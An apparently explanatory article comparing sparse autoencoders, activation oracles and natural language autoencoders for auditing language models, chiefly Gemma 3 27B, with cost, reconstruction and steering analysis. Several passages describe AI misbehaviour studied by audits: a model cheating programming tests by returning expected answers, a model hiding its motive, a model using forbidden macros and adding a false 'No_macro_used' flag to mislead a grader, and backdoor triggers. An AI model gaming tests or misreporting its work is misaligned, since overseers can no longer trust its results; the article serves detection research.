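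Activation oracles were one of the two best tools that used the model's internals. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, they beat ordinary conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs helped little on any type of model. On models trained with KTO, access to internals lowered success by almost four percentage points on average. That average includes a steering method that did badly everywhere, so it may understate how well the oracles did.

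Both tools helped most clearly with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. The agent discovered this through ordinary conversation in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it succeeded in 8, after seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government. With the oracle, it succeeded in 14. With each of two automated prompting tools, which don't use activations, it succeeded in 15. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the results are probably better than one should expect on a new model.

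An agent can also fail to use the right clue from a tool. One model cheats on programming problems by writing code that returns the tests' expected answers. The SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general coding questions and didn't discover the cheating.

The comparison used both tools in a limited way. The agent received results for 50 fixed prompts and couldn't apply either tool to its own conversations, whereas successful agents in the reward-model audit first provoked a strange behaviour and then examined the activations behind it. AuditBench also put the same question to the oracle every time, so the agent couldn't ask its own. The SAE read layer 50 and the oracle read layer 40, so the difference in their results may not come only from the type of tool.

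The figures above come from the paper and differ slightly from those in the benchmark's March 2026 announcement. After the announcement, the researchers found that some of the KTO training data had user messages where the model's answers should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared an activation oracle, an NLA and an SAE on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. The team included developers of both the original oracles and the NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want the result they got.

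They first used an automated system to look for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to many prompts. For each behaviour, an agent edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred in new answers. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error in a function called randomNum. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's parameters caused the error. If so, renaming the parameters should make the error disappear.

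The researchers then gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and one proposed edit, and had it estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of the three tools up to five times. None of these did better than a predictor that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor. It also held when the researchers tried to get the predictors to use the tools better.

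The tools helped in some cases. For randomNum, the NLA described the model as probably generating a random integer between "min" and "max", which helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the cause. In other cases the output missed the relevant information or was misleading, which cancelled the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were normally visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

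This is consistent with the reward-model audit. The flawed Haiku model had learned to hide its motive, so the transcripts showed little sign of it, and a tool that revealed something about reward models could add a lot. Most of the behaviours Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied were simpler, such as coding mistakes or unusual choices in a story. Activations are less likely to add anything when a capable reader can already see the likely cause in the prompt.

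### Use in system cards

Anthropic often uses these tools in its system cards, the reports on testing that it publishes with new models. In one example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told during training to complete a task without macros (short commands that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model wrote nothing like this in its output.

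A reader of the transcript could already see that the model had broken the rule and made a false statement about it. The NLA's output added the claim that the model was thinking about a grader. Karvonen and colleagues recommend distinguishing explicitly between what the transcript shows and what the tool adds, because most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, which makes it hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

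They also warn that statements about a model's beliefs often suggest that those beliefs caused its behavior. For example, a system card might report that a model thought bypassing its permissions was legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions if it had thought bypassing them was wrong, and a description of its activations gives limited evidence for that. They advise testing such claims by changing the prompt or the activations where possible, and otherwise treating them as suggestive. In the macro case, one could remove every sign of grading from the task and see whether the model still added the false variable. This would be hard to do cleanly, because a heavily trained model may expect a grader even when the prompt doesn't mention one.

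## Cost, coverage and causal tests compared on Gemma 3 27B

Gemma 3 27B is the most convenient model for comparing the two kinds of tool. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for every layer of the chat version, and one of Anthropic's NLAs is for layer 41, so both can be used on the same activation. Llama 3.3 70B also has both, but its public SAE is for layer 50 and its NLA is for layer 53.

### The cost of reading one activation

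The residual stream of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers. An SAE's encoder multiplies them by a matrix with one row per feature, which takes two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per weight. For 16,384 features, that is

2 × 5,376 × 16,384 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁸ operations

A language model also needs roughly two operations per weight for every token it writes. The verbalizer has 27 billion weights, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the length of a description at about 500 tokens, so one description takes

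500 × 2 × 27 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.7 × 10¹³ operations

This is about 150,000 times as many. If the verbalizer stopped after 200 tokens, the ratio would still be about 60,000. The table compares both tools with the 5.4 × 10¹⁰ operations that Gemma itself needs to process one token.

| Tool | Operations per token read | Compared with running Gemma | Operations for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 16,000 features, one layer | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 0.3% | 1.8 × 10¹² |
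| SAE, 262,000 features, one layer | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 5% | 2.8 × 10¹³ |
| SAEs, 16,000 features, all 62 layers | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 20% | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| NLA, one layer | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 500 times | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ |

Scanning a 10,000-token transcript with the wider SAE therefore takes about as much compute as generating a single NLA description. Describing every token of the same transcript with the NLA means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. They also rule out running an NLA on every token during a production model's reinforcement learning, where SAEs or linear probes might still be practical.

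Neuronpedia runs the Gemma NLA trained by Anthropic. Under the limit it set in May 2026, one user could get descriptions of 1,920 activations an hour. At that rate, describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours.

Describing only some tokens saves money but can miss a state that the model represents briefly. If a state is present on 1% of the tokens, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including any of them. Averaging neighbouring activations also saves money. Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbalizer on averages of up to 256 tokens, which would cover the transcript in 40 descriptions. Anthropic trained the public Gemma NLA on single activations, so it might do badly on wide averages.

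An SAE also needs a language model to label its features, but only once per feature. At the price that Paulo and colleagues reported in 2024, labeling all 262,144 features in a dictionary would cost about $52, and testing the labels would cost about $1,500. After that, looking up a label is free. An NLA has to write new text for every activation, and someone then has to read it or pay for another model to search it.

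### The cost of training

Google DeepMind has already trained the Gemma SAEs, and Anthropic has trained the NLA at layer 41. The difference in the compute needed for training matters to anyone who needs another layer or another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 H100 processors for 1.5 days, or 576 GPU-hours, of reinforcement learning to raise the FVE of a Gemma 3 27B NLA from 0.38 to 0.71. That total excludes the supervised warm start for the verbalizer and the reconstructor, and the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start.

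If every layer took as long, training NLAs for all 62 would take about 36,000 GPU-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in about 90.

An NLA also needs much more memory than an SAE. At two bytes per weight, its verbalizer takes up 54 GB and its reconstructor, which Hugging Face lists at 19 billion parameters, another 38 GB. An SAE with 262,000 features takes up less than 6 GB, and one with 16,000 features about 0.35 GB. Hardware that can run Gemma 3 27B usually has room for an SAE as well, but not for an NLA.

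### Why the FVE figures can't be ranked

Both kinds of tool report how well they reconstruct activations, but an NLA's 0.71 and an SAE's FVE measure different things and can't be compared directly.

The main difference is how developers scale the activations. McDougall and colleagues divide all the activations at one site by the same number during training. This leaves the FVE unchanged, because the reconstruction error and the total variance shrink by the same factor. NLA developers scale each activation separately to length 1, which changes the FVE.

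Suppose the activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10), which have a mean of zero. A tool reconstructs the two long ones perfectly and returns the mean for the two short ones. Without scaling, the total squared error is 2 and the total variance is 202, so the FVE is 0.99. If every activation is scaled to length 1, the error is still 2 but the variance is only 4, so the FVE is 0.5.

In early experiments on Gemma 3 27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rare activation vectors that were far longer than the rest. An SAE's unscaled FVE could depend heavily on how well the SAE reconstructs these few, while the scaled FVE gives them no extra weight. The NLA's score also ignores length, whereas an SAE has to reproduce it.

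The data differ too. McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction on text like Gemma's pretraining data, excluding special tokens, and their published curves are for Gemma 3 1B. The model card for the public verbalizer, *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av* by kitft, gives an FVE of 0.763, measured on the NLA's own training mixture of chat and web text. This is higher than the paper's 0.71 for the same model. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the community developer ceselder, reports a rise in FVE from 0.53 to about 0.78 on layer 42 of another model of the same size, but the higher score doesn't mean that NLA is better than Gemma's.

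Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for layer 41, so a fair comparison is possible. Both tools would need to run on the same tokens from the same conversations, with every activation and reconstruction scaled to length 1 before calculating the FVE. Even then, the tool with the higher FVE might not be the more informative one. An SAE's decoder only adds up directions, while the NLA's reconstructor is a language model that can use its own knowledge to fill in what a description leaves out.

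### What each tool can cover

The SAEs cover three sites in each of the 62 layers, for both the pretrained and the chat version, while the NLA covers only the residual stream at one layer of the chat version. A user who wants to know where in the network a concept first appears therefore needs the SAEs. The NLA can also miss something that is clear only at another layer. In Anthropic's reward-model audit, for example, descriptions from NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

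At the layer it does read, the NLA can express more than an SAE. An SAE outputs a list of features with strengths, which doesn't specify how the features relate to each other. For example, features for Alice, Bob, lending and books could all be active on both "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A dictionary might have a feature for the lender, but this isn't guaranteed. An NLA's text description can state who lent the book.

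Using Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, Lek and colleagues tested whether NLA descriptions contain such details. A judge model answered a question about a text using either the description of that text or the description of a closely related text with a different answer. Before reinforcement learning, the judge gave the correct answer 2 to 3 times as much probability with the matching description as with the other one. After the first few hundred training updates, it gave roughly 3 to 11 times as much.

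For the public Gemma 3 27B NLA, the same judge answered 85.7% of questions correctly across 12 classification tasks, including topic, sentiment, grammatical tense and whether a name appeared in the text. It also predicted whether Gemma would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, with an F1 of 84.1%. These results are surprisingly good given that three-quarters of the claims in the descriptions lack support in the text. A judge choosing from a few answers can ignore most of the false details, but an auditor without a list of possible answers can't ignore them.

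The NLA might also read information that isn't stored along a single direction. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each 1 or −1, and the model uses whether they match. The matching cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), point in opposite directions, so no single direction represents "match". An SAE could learn one feature for each case, but a person would have to notice that both mean "match". McDougall and colleagues list finding truly nonlinear features as an open problem.

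A verbalizer can use its many layers to compute that the numbers match, but its training does little to reward writing only that. The two matching cases average to zero, so by the formula from Lek and colleagues, the word "match" alone doesn't lower the reconstruction error. Training would instead reward writing "both positive", from which a reader could work out the match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that NLAs may in principle be able to access nonlinear information.

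They also say that an NLA can't currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model is running. A user also can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence. Gemma Scope 2's transcoders are better for studying the first two, although Šekrst and Geld point out that each attribution graph takes a lot of human work.

### Information that may not go into words

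Some information in an activation may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to state its own trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it, and an NLA that starts as a copy of the model might have the same limitation. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far, but that is only mildly reassuring because an audit doesn't normally reveal what its tools have missed.

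An NLA may be able to describe something that its model fails to report. Qwen3-8B identified writers' native languages better from NLA descriptions than from the writers' own essays. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why descriptions might omit useful information: the activation doesn't contain it, training doesn't reward mentioning it, or the verbalizer hasn't learned to mention it yet. They think the third reason applies to secret words and steered concepts, because scores on both kept rising for most of training.

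A linear probe can help separate these cases. If a probe finds the property in the same activations, the information is there and the verbalizer is failing to express it. The next step would be to add training examples that mention the property. Chalnev's verbalizer, for example, became much better at identifying a text's language after training on text in other languages, so the problem there was the training data. It would take repeated failures of such training to make a good case that the property can't be verbalized.

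SAEs have a similar problem with labels. Meng and colleagues found that Neuronpedia's labels vary substantially in reliability. This is less serious than it is for an NLA, whose only output is text, because a researcher can still measure whether an SAE feature predicts a behaviour, and use it in a monitor, when its label is wrong or missing.

### Repeating a reading

An SAE's encoder is a fixed calculation, so the same activation always gives the same features at the same strengths. An NLA samples its description from the verbalizer's word probabilities at a temperature of 1, so two descriptions of the same activation usually differ. Always choosing the most probable word would make the description repeatable, but any false statement in it would also repeat, and the verbalizer's uncertainty would no longer be visible.

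It is usually better to take several descriptions and count how many contain the same claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues averaged the steering directions from five descriptions in their experiment with rewards for even numbers, then repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. If a true claim appears in 60% of descriptions, the chance that all five omit it is about 1%. But five descriptions take five times as much compute as one, and a false claim can also recur.

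The SAE's repeatability is also limited, since another training run would find partly different features. Users can check this with Gemma Scope 2, because McDougall and colleagues released SAEs trained with different seeds for one combination of width and L0 at each of the four selected layers. A researcher who finds an interesting feature in one of these SAEs can look for a close match in the SAEs trained with other seeds. The four layers include layer 40 but not layer 41.

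An equivalent check for the public Gemma NLA would require training a second one. Training noise can be large in NLAs too. Bazzani and Mossing trained each of their versions with three seeds, and scores on their test of invented tool results varied so much between seeds that they didn't use that test to compare versions.

### Testing a reading by changing the model

A researcher steering Gemma with a feature can use the feature's normal values to judge how much to add. If the feature usually activates at strengths between 20 and 80, adding 50 imitates its normal activation, while adding 500 may break the model. The researcher can also remove exactly what the feature contributes on one token by subtracting its value times its direction.

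Steering with an edited NLA description doesn't require searching for a feature, and it can test ideas for which the dictionary has none. But the change has no natural size, because the method scales the difference between the two reconstructions to a chosen length.

This stretching can be a serious problem when the edit barely changes the reconstruction. Two reconstructions of length 1 that are 2 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 0.035. Stretching this vector to half the length of the activation, as in the rhyme experiment, makes it 14 times longer. Any part of it that came from the wording rather than the meaning grows by the same factor.

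Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their reward edit with a random direction, which rules out general disruption. A stricter control would be to reword the sentence without changing its meaning, scale the resulting difference to the same length as the edit, and steer with that. If this paraphrase changed Gemma's behaviour as much as the edit did, the edit's effect would not be evidence for the claim.

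The published evidence for steering Gemma 3 27B is also stronger for features than for edited descriptions. Vetter and colleagues made most of the model's answers misaligned by steering a single feature, while the main tests of edited descriptions were on Claude models. In the rhyme experiment, fewer than 80% of the steered couplets ended in "mouse" or "house", partly because some of the text degenerated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they were only trying to show that the descriptions are causally related to the output, not to outperform existing steering methods.

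### Using both on one transcript

Because an SAE takes less computation per token than an NLA, a researcher can run the SAE over all 10,000 tokens first, pick 50 where relevant features are unusually active, and get NLA descriptions of only those. That takes about 0.5% of the computation needed to describe every token. Describing another 50 tokens chosen at random could reveal something for which the SAE's dictionary has no feature.

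Both tools have public demos where users can try them on a single prompt. The demo by McDougall and colleagues focuses on safety-related features. The demo of Anthropic's NLAs offers free chat and preset scenarios, such as a secret word or a multi-step question. Users can also edit the model's side of the conversation there, for instance changing "cat" to "dog", and then get a description of the activation on the new word.

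This makes it easy to compare two versions of a prompt that differ only in one suspected cue. For the SAE, the result is the change in a feature's value. For the NLA, one could take ten descriptions of each version and count how many mention the concept. A change from one to nine would be informative, but a change from four to six could easily be chance.

Users can also check one tool's wording against the other's. Neuronpedia's page for one layer-41 feature, labelled "concept definitions", shows no score for the label, but a button there sends the feature's direction to the NLA. The site can then score a label by how close its meaning is to the NLA's description. Neuronpedia's developers found that this works somewhat better using only the description's last paragraph, which tends to be about the token itself. Agreement between the label and the description is useful as a quick filter, but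 both can be wrong in the same way.

### Matching tools to tasks

The table gives a starting point for common tasks on Gemma 3 27B and the check that each most needs.

| Task | Tool to try first | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor every token for a known concept | A linear probe, or an SAE feature if it tests as well | Text with misleading vocabulary, and realistic cases without it |
| Explain an odd answer with no obvious cause | The NLA, on tokens around the answer | Change the suspected cause in the prompt and run it again |
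| Look for unexpected topics in many transcripts | An SAE over all tokens | Read examples of the feature instead of relying on its label |
| Find the depth at which a concept appears | SAEs from several layers | A probe at the same layers |
| Trace how the model reached an answer | Transcoders and an attribution graph | Suppress or swap features in Gemma itself |
| Change a behaviour by steering | An SAE feature or a vector from contrasting texts | Random directions of the same length |
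| Test an idea for which no feature exists | An edited NLA description | A paraphrase with the same meaning |
| Audit a fine-tuned copy for a hidden aim | Varied prompting, then the NLA | Repeat the reading on the original Gemma |
| Predict the effect of changing a prompt | Neither: run the changed prompt | Several samples of each version |
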